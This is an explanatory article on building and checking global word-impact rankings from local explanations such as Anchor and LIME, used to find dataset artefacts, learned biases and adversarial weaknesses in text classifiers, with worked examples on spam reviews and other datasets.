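# Using global word-impact rankings to find dataset artefacts, learned biases and adversarial weaknesses in text classifiers

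## What a word-impact ranking is and what it can reveal

A text classifier assigns each document to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or non-spam. A global word-impact ranking lists the words that most influence a classifier across a whole collection of documents. To make one, an analyst scores how much each word influences the classifier in each document, combines each word's scores into one number per class, and keeps the top k words for each class, often ten or twenty. Developers and auditors use these lists to look for flaws in the data or the model that overall accuracy does not show.

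In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2024) built rankings of this kind for several tasks, including classifying Amazon reviews of toys and games as spam or non-spam. Their first example uses BERT, a 2018 language model that developers adapt to a task by training it further on labelled examples. "Christmas" is among the ten words that most push this classifier towards "spam".

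An analyst can't conclude much from that yet, because it has several possible explanations. Paid reviewers may be busiest before the holidays, in which case "Christmas" is weak but real evidence of spam. The spam in the dataset may have been collected mostly in December. The word may also be a proxy for something else, such as the good mood of people writing about presents. Or the effect may be specific to one model. For DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, Mor and colleagues list the top ten words for spam as "great", "love", "loves", "fun", "favorite", "awesome", "wonderful", "loved", "classic" and "perfect". "Christmas" is absent, though the two lists may differ in more than the model used.

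A more basic worry is that the spam and non-spam labels may be swapped. The DeBERTa list for spam is all praise, while the list for non-spam includes "broke", "disappointed", "waste" and "poor". Mor and colleagues plausibly take this to mean that spam reviews promote products and honest ones complain. But *Leveraging Big Data Frameworks for Spam Detection in Amazon Reviews* (Khatun, Akter and colleagues, 2025), which uses the phone-accessories part of what appears to be the same corpus, codes spam as 0 and non-spam as 1, and reports a correlation of 0.91 between the class and the star rating. On that coding the high-star reviews are the non-spam ones, and the words of praise would belong to the opposite class. Neither paper establishes which interpretation is right for the toy reviews.

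The thesis *Spam Review Detection through Behavioral and Linguistic Approaches*, which analyses an Amazon dataset of the same size (26.7 million reviews), describes computing a spam score from thirteen features of reviewers' behaviour. The labels here may have come from a similar score, though that is a guess. If they did, a review's wording did not decide its label, and every word in the ranking is at best an indirect sign of how the reviewer behaved. We therefore need to know what "spam" means in this dataset before interpreting "Christmas". If the toy reviews resemble the phone accessory reviews, the classifier may mostly be separating happy customers from unhappy ones.

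### How a local explanation scores tokens

A classifier of this type outputs a probability for each class. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) divides the computation into two parts. The first turns the text into a feature vector **f**, which is a list of numbers. The second computes the class probabilities **p** = softmax(**Wf** + **b**), where **W** and **b** are learned weights and softmax converts any list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, so a review that gets 0.93 for spam and 0.07 for non-spam is classified as spam. People can't tell from **f** or the weights why the classifier made a prediction, so explanation methods trace the prediction back to the words.

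A local explanation is a set of scores for how much each token contributed to the decision on one document. A token is one occurrence of a word, or of a piece of a word, at one position, so a review that contains "great" twice has two tokens of it, each with its own score. The common methods compute the scores quite differently:

- Anchor keeps one token in place, randomly replaces other words, and measures how often the prediction stays the same.
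- LIME deletes random words, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a simple linear formula to the results; a word's weight in the formula is its score.
- SHAP treats the tokens as players in a cooperative game and averages how much the prediction changes when a token joins each possible subset of the others.
- Gradient methods measure how sharply the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a token. Integrated Gradients, a well-known variant, adds up these responses along a path from a neutral reference input to the actual text.
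- Attention weights are numbers that a transformer (the type of network that BERT belongs to) computes internally to set how much each position draws on every other; some analysts use them as scores.

Anchor deserves a closer look because the "Christmas" result depends on it. In the version that Mor and colleagues use, a small language model called DistilBERT fills the gaps, sampling each replacement from the 500 words it rates likeliest there. Write f(d) for the predicted class of document d, and x for a random variant of d. The word w at position i is an anchor if

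Pr[ f(x) = f(d) | w stays at position i ] ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the analyst sets. Take the invented review "Bought this for Christmas, my niece was thrilled". One variant might be "Sold it after Christmas, my dog was confused". If nearly all such variants still come out as spam, "Christmas" is an anchor of that review.

LIME produces a graded score. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, choose the linear formula g that minimises the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over the sampled variants z, where f(z) is the classifier's probability for the class in question and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the variant gets further from the original. They also cap the number of words in the formula so that a person can read it.

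Anchor, LIME and SHAP need only the classifier's outputs, so an analyst can run them on a commercial system whose parameters are secret. However, they require a large number of queries per document. Gradient methods and attention weights require access to the model's internals. So do layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, which pass the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the words.

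Different explanation methods can give conflicting scores for the same model. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a tweet. An explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model used, therefore needs testing. Without this test, the ranking may reflect quirks of the explanation method.

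### Why one document at a time is not enough

A local explanation covers only one document, even if it is perfectly faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a lot across the dataset but little in a given text, or the reverse. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) gives the example of a model that decides whether one sentence contradicts another. If the explanation for one pair gives "not" a very high score, the model may have learned a crude rule that "not" means contradiction, or it may have handled the negation properly in this sentence. The explanation looks the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires checking many inputs, and a developer who checks only a handful may generalise from unrepresentative ones.

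An aggregation function combines all the scores a word received, in every document where it occurs, into one number per class. There are several such functions, and they produce quite different rankings, mainly because they treat very common and very rare words differently.

A ranking is not the only way to combine scores. Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 film reviews from the IMDB site that a BERT classifier had predicted to be negative, and grouped them by which tokens had the highest scores. In one group, about 5% of the sample, the top tokens were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". The reviewers had written things like "3 out of 10", and the classifier was picking up the grade. At least 12% of all the IMDB reviews contain a rating of this sort. Someone reading highlighted reviews one by one might have noticed a "3" here and there without seeing how widespread the habit was. (Whether this is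 a flaw is debatable, since a human reader would use the grade too. It is certainly a problem if the point of the classifier is to judge reviews that come without one.)

### Artefacts, biases and weaknesses

An analyst uses a ranking to look for three kinds of flaw, and "Christmas" can illustrate them all. Suppose the people who assembled the toy reviews took most of their spam from December and their honest reviews from the whole year.

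A dataset artefact is a pattern that predicts the label because of how people collected or labelled the data, not because of the task. For example, the spam in a dataset might include hundreds of reviews like "Bought this for Christmas, works as described", where "Christmas" is common only because of the month in which the reviews were collected.

A classifier has a learned bias when a word, a phrase or a mention of a group systematically pushes its predictions towards one class, whatever the context. For example, "The wheel fell off before Christmas and nobody answered my emails" gets a higher spam probability than the same complaint with "Tuesday" in place of "Christmas".

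An adversarial weakness is a change to the text that should not change the correct label but does change the prediction. The classifier accepts "Solid wooden blocks, no splinters" as an honest review but flags it once the writer adds "a Christmas present".

In this example, the same word involves a dataset artefact, a learned bias and an adversarial weakness. The December sampling linked the word to a label, the model learned to rely on that link, and anyone who discovers this can use the word to shift the prediction. The three flaws can also occur separately. A model may ignore an artefact, which leaves no bias to exploit. A bias may come from the language model's pretraining text, even when nothing is wrong with the labelled data.

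Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. One of its influential words was "Posting", which is part of the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Testing on the held-out posts could not reveal this artefact because they came from the same newsgroups. On web pages about the two subjects, which have no such headers, accuracy fell to 57.3%. A learned bias with worse consequences occurs in toxicity detection, where the word "gay" often leads classifiers to label a text as toxic. Ebert and colleagues report that "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" received a toxicity probability of 0.85.

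### Correlation in the data and reliance by the model

If a word is suspiciously common in one class, it correlates with that label in the data, but this doesn't show that the model has learned a bad rule. A model relies on a word if changing the word changes the model's prediction. Correlation can be measured by counting words in the data, while testing for reliance requires an experiment on the model.

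In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) measured both the patterns in a dataset and how models use them. Their main task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. In MNLI, a large crowdsourced dataset for this task, "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 with contradiction, meaning the odds that a pair is a contradiction are almost three times as high when the word is present. This ratio describes only the dataset, so to test how models use such patterns, they took ten surface features that correlated with a label and had a language model rewrite examples to remove the feature while preserving the relation between the two sentences. They then measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label dropped.

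BERT relied on nine of the ten features, and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative, on six. Neither model relied on the feature with the strongest correlation, a combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, which has an odds ratio of 10.01. Rewriting to remove one feature may disturb others, so the measured drops probably overstate the effect of each feature alone. If anything, this makes the null result for the strongest correlation more convincing.

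A classifier can also rely heavily on a word that has no strong correlation with either class. In the IMDB data, the token "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, but the classifier gave it heavy weight in phrases like "3 out of 10". An analyst who screens the data by single-word counts alone would miss this. When Ebert and colleagues grouped the reviews by word-and-class statistics without the explanation scores, reviews with numeric ratings made up only 12% of the best group, compared with 98% when they used the scores.

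A shortcut, which many papers call a spurious feature, is a feature that the model relies on although it does not determine the correct label. Reliance alone does not make a word a shortcut, because the model may also rely on genuine cues, and ideally it does. A genuine cue is a word that would help a competent reader decide on the label.

A word-impact ranking is more direct evidence of reliance than any count, because the scores come from probing the model, but it is still indirect. Anchor keeps "Christmas" in place and varies the rest of the review, whereas reliance is defined by what happens when "Christmas" itself changes. Mor and colleagues did test the effect of changing a word, but not with "Christmas". When they appended "It is just a small item" to every toy review of the opposite class, accuracy dropped by 60%; with "usual" in place of "small", it dropped by 8%. None of the eight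 sentences they report contains "Christmas". The obvious experiment would be to swap "Christmas" for "birthday" across the test reviews.

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends planting artificial shortcut words in the training data and confirming that the model uses them. Explanations can then be checked against words the model is already known to rely on. Human annotations cannot show which words the model uses, since annotators can only mark the words they themselves would use.

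### How the method developed

In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues combined LIME scores into a global importance for each word, though mainly to choose which explanations to show a user. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (2019), van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas found that this importance did not reliably represent the model's behaviour and proposed alternatives, called GALE. FIND (2020) used word clouds to show what each internal feature of a network responds to, so that people could switch off the bad features. In a 2022 preprint, Ebert and colleagues moved from lists to clusters. In 2024 Mor and colleagues made the aggregation of anchors up to 30 times faster. Nearly all of these experiments used classifiers of BERT's generation or older, and even the 2026 work by Ravuru and Srivastava tests BERT and RoBERTa. Their work adds an automatic check of whether a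 classifier relies on suspicious patterns, which are proposed by a large language model rather than drawn from aggregated explanations.

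## Building the ranking

To build a ranking, an analyst must decide which documents to explain, which classes to rank words for, which local method to use, how to aggregate the scores, which words to filter out and how many to keep. Even with the same classifier and local explanations, two aggregation functions can produce top-ten lists with no words in common.

### Documents and classes

Analysts usually explain documents that the classifier did not see in training. Mor and colleagues use the test set (11,000 reviews for the toys dataset) and work only with texts of up to 200 characters. They found fewer anchors and less meaningful results in longer texts, where each token has less influence. Their ranking therefore covers only short reviews, and the classifier may rely on other words in long ones.

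When the test set is too small, words can be scored on the training texts instead. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) did this for SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences. However, a model may have memorised some of its training texts, so a word's influence there may not carry over to new ones.

The analyst then groups the documents by class, normally the class that the classifier predicted. Mor and colleagues include every document assigned to the class, whether or not the prediction was right. Other methods keep only the correct predictions, as Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) did in *Class Explanations* for a classifier that predicts whether a speech in the Swedish parliament came from a Social Democrat or a Moderate. This shows how the classifier succeeds, but someone looking for flaws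 also needs the failures. For example, if the word "Christmas" causes the classifier to flag honest reviews as spam, keeping only correct predictions discards those reviews. Saynova and colleagues note that one can instead explain only the errors, which seems better for debugging.

The classes may need adjusting. One of Mor and colleagues' datasets, tweets about the coronavirus, came with five sentiment labels. They merged "extremely negative" with "negative" and "extremely positive" with "positive", because too few anchors separated the extreme classes from the ordinary ones. The number of classes also affects what a local score means. With two classes, a word that counts against one counts in favour of the other, so a single LIME explanation covers both. With twenty, as van der Linden and colleagues point out, the explanation covers only the predicted class, and the analyst can't tell from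 a low score whether the word matters for the other nineteen.

A class can also be too broad a unit for aggregating scores. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for customer-service messages written by chatbots. The scores are aggregated separately for each dialogue act, such as a customer stating which area a hotel should be in, so each act has one list of AI-like words and one of human-like words. When a new message arrives, the system looks up the lists for the acts it contains and adds up the scores. An operator then sees words relevant to this message and not just to the dataset as a whole.

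### From local scores to counts

Anchor gives a yes or no for each token, so aggregating its output mostly means counting. For a word w and a class c, the analyst goes through all documents that the classifier assigned to c and records two numbers:

- A⁺(w, c), the number of occurrences of w that are anchors
- A⁻(w, c), the number of occurrences of w that are not anchors

If a review contains "great" twice and only one of the two tokens is an anchor, it adds one to each count.

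Graded scores are harder to combine because scores from different documents are not on the same scale. Van der Linden and colleagues explain that the size of a LIME weight depends on the number of words in the explanation and on the probability it approximates. A weight of 0.3 therefore means something different in a five-word tweet than in a long newsgroup post, but a simple sum treats the two as equal. One remedy is to rescale the scores within each document so that their squares add up to one. Counting anchors avoids the problem, but it treats a token that barely reaches the threshold τ the same as one that preserves the prediction every time.

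Many models also split uncommon words into pieces, and each piece gets its own score. Wang and colleagues add the pieces' scores. *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2022) takes the highest one. Adding probably favours long words, since they have more pieces.

It is hard to say in general how much the choice of local method affects the final list. *PLEX* (2025), which explains text classifiers based on large language models without perturbing the text, compares its scores with LIME's on an emotion-detection task. The two methods agreed on the most important word in a sentence nearly 80% of the time, but the overlap was 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three. Averaging over thousands of documents will remove some of this disagreement, but not systematic differences, such as a method always scoring the last word of a sentence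 highly.

### Four aggregation functions

The oldest function comes from the 2016 LIME paper. Applied to anchors, it is

square root: √A⁺(w, c)

Taking the root doesn't change the order of the words, so this ranking is the same as one by raw anchor count. The root matters for the function's original purpose, which was to choose example explanations. That procedure adds up the scores of the words that the chosen explanations cover, and the root stops a few very common words from dominating the total. *L2GTX* (2026) applies the same formula to patterns in time series.

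Van der Linden and colleagues objected that it assumes a word matters more to the model the more often it occurs. In text this favours words like "the" and "is", which pick up a little score in a great many documents. Their first alternative divides by the number of occurrences:

average: A⁺(w, c) / (A⁺(w, c) + A⁻(w, c))

The version above is for anchors. With LIME scores, the choice of divisor matters. Van der Linden and colleagues divide by the number of documents in which the word has a nonzero weight, whereas Saynova and colleagues divide by all its occurrences in the explained texts. Suppose a word appears once in each of a hundred documents, but LIME includes it in its short explanation for only one of them. The word keeps its full score when divided by one, but only a hundredth of it when divided by a hundred.

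The average has a questionable assumption of its own, namely that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore also proposed a function that asks how evenly a word's importance is spread over the classes. One first computes the word's share for each class, h(w, c) = √A⁺(w, c) / Σ√A⁺(w, c′), where the sum runs over all classes c′. The Shannon entropy of these shares, H(w) = −Σ h(w, c) · log h(w, c), is zero if the word is an anchor in one class only, and largest if its importance is the same in all of them. The score is then

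entropy-weighted: [1 − (H(w) − Hmin) / (Hmax − Hmin)] · √A⁺(w, c)

where Hmin and Hmax are the lowest and highest entropy of any word. A word that pushes equally towards every class gets a weight of zero, and a word specific to one class keeps its full square-root score.

This weighting helps little with anchors. Mor and colleagues found that most words are anchors in at most one class, so nearly all of them have low entropy. They propose a fourth function that deals with the noise directly.

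Anchor works from random samples, so it sometimes marks a token that has nothing to do with the decision. To account for these errors, we can model the documents of class c as generated one position at a time. The analyst wants to estimate q, the distribution of influential words. At a position that is not an anchor, the word comes from a background distribution p. At an anchor position, the anchor is real with probability α, and the word then comes from q. Otherwise the anchor is a false alarm and the word comes from p.

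Under this model, w should make up a share αq(w) + (1 − α)p(w) of all anchor positions and a share p(w) of all other positions. The analyst can read both shares off the counts:

αq(w) + (1 − α)p(w) = A⁺(w) / ΣA⁺

p(w) = A⁻(w) / ΣA⁻

The sums run over all words in the documents of the class. Putting the second line into the first and solving for q gives

probabilistic score: q(w) = (1/α) · A⁺(w)/ΣA⁺ − (1/α − 1) · A⁻(w)/ΣA⁻

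Mor and colleagues get the same formula by maximising the likelihood of the documents with Lagrange multipliers. The resulting scores can be negative, which probabilities can't be, so they finish with Laplace smoothing. This adds the same constant to every score and rescales, which keeps the words in the same order.

### A worked example

Take three invented words from the documents of one class, which contain 1,000 anchor tokens and 19,000 other tokens, and set α to 0.5.

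| Word | A⁺ | A⁻ | Square root | Average | Probabilistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 40 | 1,960 | 6.32 | 0.02 | −0.023 |
| refund | 60 | 40 | 7.75 | 0.60 | 0.118 |
| lavender | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

For "refund" the calculation is 2 · 60/1,000 − 40/19,000, or about 0.118.

An analyst would want "refund" at the top, since it occurs 100 times and is an anchor in most of those occurrences. The square root puts it first, but "the" comes close behind, even though only 2% of its occurrences are anchors. The average puts "lavender" first based on a single token. Only the probabilistic score puts "refund" well ahead of both "the" and "lavender".

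The score for "the" is negative because it has fewer anchors than false alarms alone should produce. Setting α to 0.5 assumes that 500 of the 1,000 anchors are false alarms. "The" makes up 10.3% of the ordinary tokens, so about 52 of those 500 should fall on it by chance. It has only 40 anchors in total, so there is no sign that it influences the classifier. "Refund" has 60 anchors, compared with one expected false alarm. "Lavender" has one anchor and no expected false alarms, which is only slight evidence of influence, so its score is small.

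The entropy-weighted score for "the" depends on how often it is an anchor in the other class. If it is also an anchor 40 times there, its weight drops to zero, assuming that other words in the data cover the full range of entropies. If it is an anchor 10 times there, its score is about 0.5. If it is never an anchor there, it keeps the full score of 6.32, which is why the method struggles when anchors rarely occur in more than one class.

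The result depends on α, the analyst's guess about how often an anchor is real. At α = 1 there are no false alarms, and the probabilistic score ranks words exactly as the square root does. In this example, "the" overtakes "lavender" once α is above roughly 0.62. Mor and colleagues set it to 0.5. An analyst who doesn't know how noisy the anchors are could try a few values and see which words change rank.

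### The same errors in real lists

Mor and colleagues print top-ten lists, without removing stop words, for the non-spam toy reviews and for the spam reviews in a second Amazon category, home and kitchen goods. (The doubts about which label means spam apply here too, but they don't affect the comparison between formulas.)

| Function | Toys, non-spam | Home and kitchen, spam |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | not, but, it, the, disappointment, to, this, broke, was, small | great, love, best, good, and, my, I, perfect, loves, ever |
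| Average | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains, tone, files, obscure, faint, health | castle, boys, visited, wars, kumar, vibrant, lavender, implement, farewell, silky |
| Probabilistic | not, but, disappointment, broke, small, it, would, waste, only, price | great, love, best, excellent, perfect, loves, wonderful, happy, pleased, good |

The square root promotes "the", "to", "this", "and" and "my". The average promotes unusual words with no obvious connection to spam, including "lavender". Some of them, like "narrower" or "stains", could come from genuine complaints, but the list doesn't show whether they occurred once or fifty times.

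In both categories, six of the probabilistic score's ten words are also on the square root's list, and none are on the average's. Some common words remain, such as "it" and "would" on the toy list. Removing them all would not necessarily be better, since "not" and "but" are plausible signs of a complaint.

In the coronavirus tweets, both frequency-sensitive functions rank the same eight words highest for positive sentiment, including "hand" (mostly from "hand sanitizer"), "help" and "safe". The square-root function then ranks "19" ninth and "corona" fifteenth, two words that no stop-word list would have caught. The probabilistic function drops them to around 50th and 750th, presumably because they appear throughout the collection but are only occasionally anchors.

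Removing the top-ranked words changes the predictions about as much with the square root and the entropy-weighted function as with the probabilistic score, so this test doesn't show that the probabilistic score is more accurate. The main reason to prefer it is that people can learn more from the list it produces.

### Filters

Many analysts delete very common and rare words. Mor and colleagues remove stop words (very common words such as "the", "and" and "it") from the candidates, along with words that occur fewer than five times. They report that this saves considerable time with a negligible loss of quality.

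But deleting stop words can hide words that the classifier relies on. "Not" and "but" head the unfiltered list for the non-spam toys and are missing from the filtered one. Pronouns are an even clearer case. Wang and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguishes surgeons from physicians by their biographies, and "she", "her", "he" and "his" were all among its ten most important words. Typical stop-word lists contain all four, so filtering would have removed most of the evidence of gender bias.

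Stop words can also carry information that people don't notice. In the study of Swedish speeches, two human annotators guessed the party correctly 58% and 56% of the time, little better than chance, while a BERT classifier reached about 78% on the test set. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the classifier detected small differences in how often the parties use ordinary words like "also". Deleting these words from the explanation would make the classifier look more sensible than it is.

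They prefer to sort the words and leave the common ones at the bottom. Dividing the LIME scores by the number of occurrences largely achieves this. The highest-ranked words for the Moderates are the Swedish for "left-wing government", "poverty alleviation" and "benefits dependency", and the lowest are "as", "one" and "a". They also tried ignoring the scores at this stage and ordering the words by the main direction of variation in their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings). This separated political vocabulary from general vocabulary, with "expenditure area" at one end and "classic" at the other. This ordering is convenient for a political scientist, but it no longer shows how strongly the classifier responds to each word.

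Rare-word filters are harder to avoid. Saynova and colleagues drop every word that appears in two or fewer speeches, which cuts the Moderate list from 2,043 words to 1,456 and the Social Democrat list from 2,085 to 1,334. However, a minimum count only crudely corrects the average, because a word that occurs five times and is an anchor each time passes a five-occurrence filter and still gets a perfect 1.00.

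Wang and colleagues use a gradual penalty instead. They take the attention that BERT's final layer pays to each token when it forms the summary vector used for classification, average it over the layer's attention heads, and multiply it by the predicted probability, with a minus sign if the prediction is negative. They then average these values for each word, normalise them over the vocabulary, take the logarithm, and subtract

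λ / log(1 + frequency)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The averaging step is less clear than it sounds. Their written formula divides every word's total by the same number, which would leave common words on top. Their pseudocode averages over the word's own occurrences, which fits their observation that words seen only a few times could get very high scores by accident. The logarithm also needs a positive number, so anyone implementing this has to handle the words with negative averages separately.

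The penalty is steep for very rare words. With λ = 6 and natural logarithms, a word that occurs once would need about 2,400 times the average attention of a word that occurs a thousand times to get the same final score. A word that occurs ten times would need only about five times that average.

Wang and colleagues report mixed results on how sensitive the method is to λ, though they consider it not very sensitive. Changing λ from 8 to 10 keeps 92% of the top 50 words, but changing it from 4 to 10 keeps 56%, so 22 of the 50 words change.

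### Related words and competing classes

A top-ten list can fill up with forms of the same word. In the toys ranking for spam, "love", "loves" and "loved" take three of the ten places. Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features*, reduce every word to its dictionary form before adding up the scores. This makes room for other words, but it can obscure an artefact that depends on one exact form. If the header word "Posting" in the newsgroup data had been merged with "post" and "posted", it would have looked like a normal word for an online discussion.

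Ventura and colleagues compute two scores for each word and class. For every document they find the group of words whose removal most reduces the probability of the class, and credit each word in the group with the size of that effect. The sum over all documents is the word's Global Absolute Influence, GAI. To find words that are specific to one class, they subtract the word's influence on all the others:

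GRI(c, w) = max[0, GAI(c, w) − Σ GAI(c′, w)]

where the sum runs over the classes c′ other than c, and GRI stands for Global Relative Influence. A word with an influence of 10 on the toxic class and 8 on the clean class gets a GRI of 2 for toxic and 0 for clean. This serves much the same purpose as the entropy weighting and is easier to read. With many classes it can be harsh, because modest influences on a dozen other classes may add up to more than a strong influence on one. And since GAI is a sum, frequent words have the same advantage as under the square root.

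### Training the classifier many times

All the formulas so far describe one trained classifier. If a developer trains it again with a different random start, some of the top words may change. Rönnqvist and colleagues designed SACX (Stable Attribution Class Explanation) to keep only the words that remain top words across repeated training runs. They tested it with a multilingual model called XLM-R on 38,760 English web texts that annotators had sorted into eight broad types, such as how-to pages, opinion and song lyrics.

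In each run, they shuffle the texts and use about two thirds for training and the rest for validation. They load the pretrained model, add a randomly initialised decision layer and train both. The classifier labels the validation texts, and Integrated Gradients scores every token for each predicted class. They use only correct predictions, keep the 20 highest-scoring words in each text, and average the scores per word and class.

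They repeat this 100 times. A word stays on the final list if at least about 70% of the runs selected it and it occurs in at least five documents. They rank the remaining words by average score.

Without the frequency requirement, the top ten words for informational texts include "lollies", "verdant", "forebears" and "exaggerating". Nine of the ten were selected in only one run out of 100, and the tenth, "colin", in three. The first word to pass the threshold is "abstract", which ranked 45th before filtering and was selected in 98% of the runs. It makes sense for a class that includes research papers. The unfiltered list has the same weakness as the average in the worked example, because a single high score that occurs by chance is enough to put a word at the top.

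SACX has two drawbacks for auditing. It requires training 100 models, and it describes what classifiers trained in a certain way tend to learn, whereas an auditor usually has one particular classifier to examine, perhaps without the data or permission to retrain it. That classifier may have a flaw that most others trained the same way lack, and SACX would filter it out as noise. The method is better suited to a developer who suspects a problem in the dataset, because an artefact in the data should influence nearly every run.

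### How many words to keep

The choice of k depends mainly on who will read the list. Mor and colleagues compute the top 20 words and print ten. Wang and colleagues had annotators check up to 50 words per dataset, and Rönnqvist and colleagues evaluate the top 100 per class, in line with earlier work on keywords in linguistics. A short list is quick to read, but for a large collection it may contain only obvious words, such as "great" and "love", and omit an artefact ranked 30th.

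A word's rank also doesn't show how strong the evidence for it is. In the worked example, "refund" and "lavender" rank first and second by probabilistic score, although "refund" appears in 60 anchors and "lavender" in only one. Printing A⁺ and A⁻ next to each word shows this difference and requires no extra computation.

Most of these rankings cover single words only. Mor and colleagues leave phrases to future work because the number of candidates grows quickly. Yuan and colleagues include phrases and score each one by averaging its tokens' scores. This takes little compute, but it can't detect a phrase like "not bad" that has an effect its separate words don't have.

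### Running cost

Anchor is very slow when applied to a whole collection. When Mor and colleagues ran the released code on 10,000 documents, it took almost two days. Optimising the code cut this to a little over an hour, which is still too long for someone who wants to try different settings.

Building the ranking takes a lot of computation because there are so many variants. As an illustration, 10,000 reviews of 35 words each contain 350,000 tokens to test. At 100 variants per token, a language model has to fill in the gaps 35 million times, and the classifier has to label every result. The real number of variants differs from token to token. Longer documents add to the work, and Mor and colleagues found that running time grows in proportion to the length limit.

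Their main change makes the computation "anytime", meaning the user can stop it at any point and have a usable list. The program goes through the documents from the classifier's most confident predictions to its least, and keeps a provisional top k calculated from the documents so far. A full run loses no accuracy. If the user stops early, the list mostly reflects the high-confidence documents and may miss words that matter in borderline cases.

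The provisional list also lets the program skip words that can no longer make the list. For each word, it computes the highest score still possible by assuming that every remaining occurrence will be an anchor. Say the 20th word on the list has 60 anchors, and another word has 5 so far with 30 occurrences to come. That word can reach 35 at most, so the program stops testing it. This saves 30% to 40% of the running time. It is safe with the square-root score, because anchor counts never go down. With the average or the probabilistic score, the 20th word's score may fall later, and the program may by then have discarded a word that belonged on the list.

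The other savings come from running Anchor itself less carefully:

- The language model chooses each replacement word from its 50 likeliest suggestions and no longer from 500. This consistently improved the quality of the list as well as the speed, possibly because the less likely suggestions produce odd sentences.
- Anchor accepts a token with less statistical certainty that it meets the threshold τ, so it needs fewer samples. Quality went up in most of the experiments and slightly down in one. Mistakes about single tokens matter less when the aggregation combines many of them.
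- The threshold τ itself drops for words that have often been anchors before, to as low as 0.55. This did the most damage to quality of any of the changes. It gives an advantage to words that did well early on, which may be part of the reason.

An analyst can also explain just a sample of the documents, at the risk of missing rare words.

Together, the changes make the computation up to 30 times faster, so it takes minutes. Their effect on quality is not entirely clear. Mor and colleagues write that the combined changes generally did no harm in one comparison but generally lowered the scores in another. About 80% of the top words stay the same, so around four words in a list of 20 are different, with larger changes in some of the experiments on BERT and logistic regression. The replacements may influence the classifier just as much on average, but one of the four missing words could be the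 artefact. A sensible compromise is to explore with the fast version and run the slow one before concluding that a dataset is clean.

Later work has looked for other ways to reduce computation. *MAnchors* (2025) stores the rules that Anchor finds for one input and adapts them to similar inputs, either by swapping in the new input's features or by tightening a rule that is too general. This could suit global rankings well, since reviews in a collection often resemble each other. The fastest option is to avoid perturbation entirely. Wang and colleagues chose attention scores partly for their speed, since the classifier only has to read each document once to give every token a score. However, it is doubtful whether attention reflects what the model used.

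## Checking that the ranking reflects the model

Anyone could guess complaint words such as "broke" and "waste" without examining the classifier, so their presence in a ranking doesn't show that the ranking reflects the model. The usual check is to delete the top-ranked words from the documents and measure how much the predictions change.

### Removing the top words

AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, puts a number on this. The analyst removes the top-ranked word from a document, then the top two, then the top three, and each time records how far the predicted class's probability has fallen from its starting value. For a list of k words, Mor and colleagues compute

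AOPC = 1/(k + 1) · average over documents of Σ [P(d) − P(dᵢ)]

where P(d) is the probability of the class for document d, dᵢ is the same document without the first i words on the list, and the sum runs from i = 1 to k. (The divisor is k + 1 because the original definition also counts the step at which nothing is missing, where the fall is zero.)

Take an invented review that a classifier labels as spam with probability 0.90, and a ranking that begins with "great", "love" and "fun".

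| Words removed | Probability of spam | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| great, love | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| great, love, fun | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The falls add up to 0.95, and dividing by four gives an AOPC of about 0.24. Suppose a second ranking has the same words in reverse order. The probability drops to 0.85 without "fun", 0.70 without "fun" and "love", and 0.50 without all three. The falls are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40, so the AOPC is about 0.16. A ranking gets a higher AOPC when it puts the most influential words first.

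An AOPC value means little without a comparison, because deleting almost any words changes the prediction slightly. Van der Linden and colleagues compare each ranking with random deletions, averaged over five runs. Mor and colleagues use a tougher baseline, which ranks each word by the share of the documents containing it that the classifier assigns to the class. This baseline needs only the classifier's predictions, not explanations. Their probabilistic ranking beats it, but there is little reason to spend hours computing anchors for a ranking that does not.

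### Two studies that disagree

In 2019, van der Linden and colleagues found that deleting words by the square-root ranking was barely better than deleting them at random, and that the ranking's first few words had no more effect than random ones. The average and the entropy-weighted function did clearly better. In 2024, Mor and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The average came last of the four functions, and the square root was close to their own probabilistic score. They got the same pattern with DeBERTa, BERT and logistic regression.

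The two groups worked with different classifiers and texts. The 2019 study used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, to judge the sentiment of sentences from review sites. It also used a convolutional network to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics.

They also used different local methods. Anchor's threshold should keep out some of the small scores that raise words like "the" in a square-root ranking based on LIME. Van der Linden and colleagues also add up the absolute values of the LIME weights, so words that count against the predicted class rank highly too. Deleting such a word raises that class's probability and lowers the AOPC. But this affects all their aggregation functions, so it can't explain by itself why one did worse.

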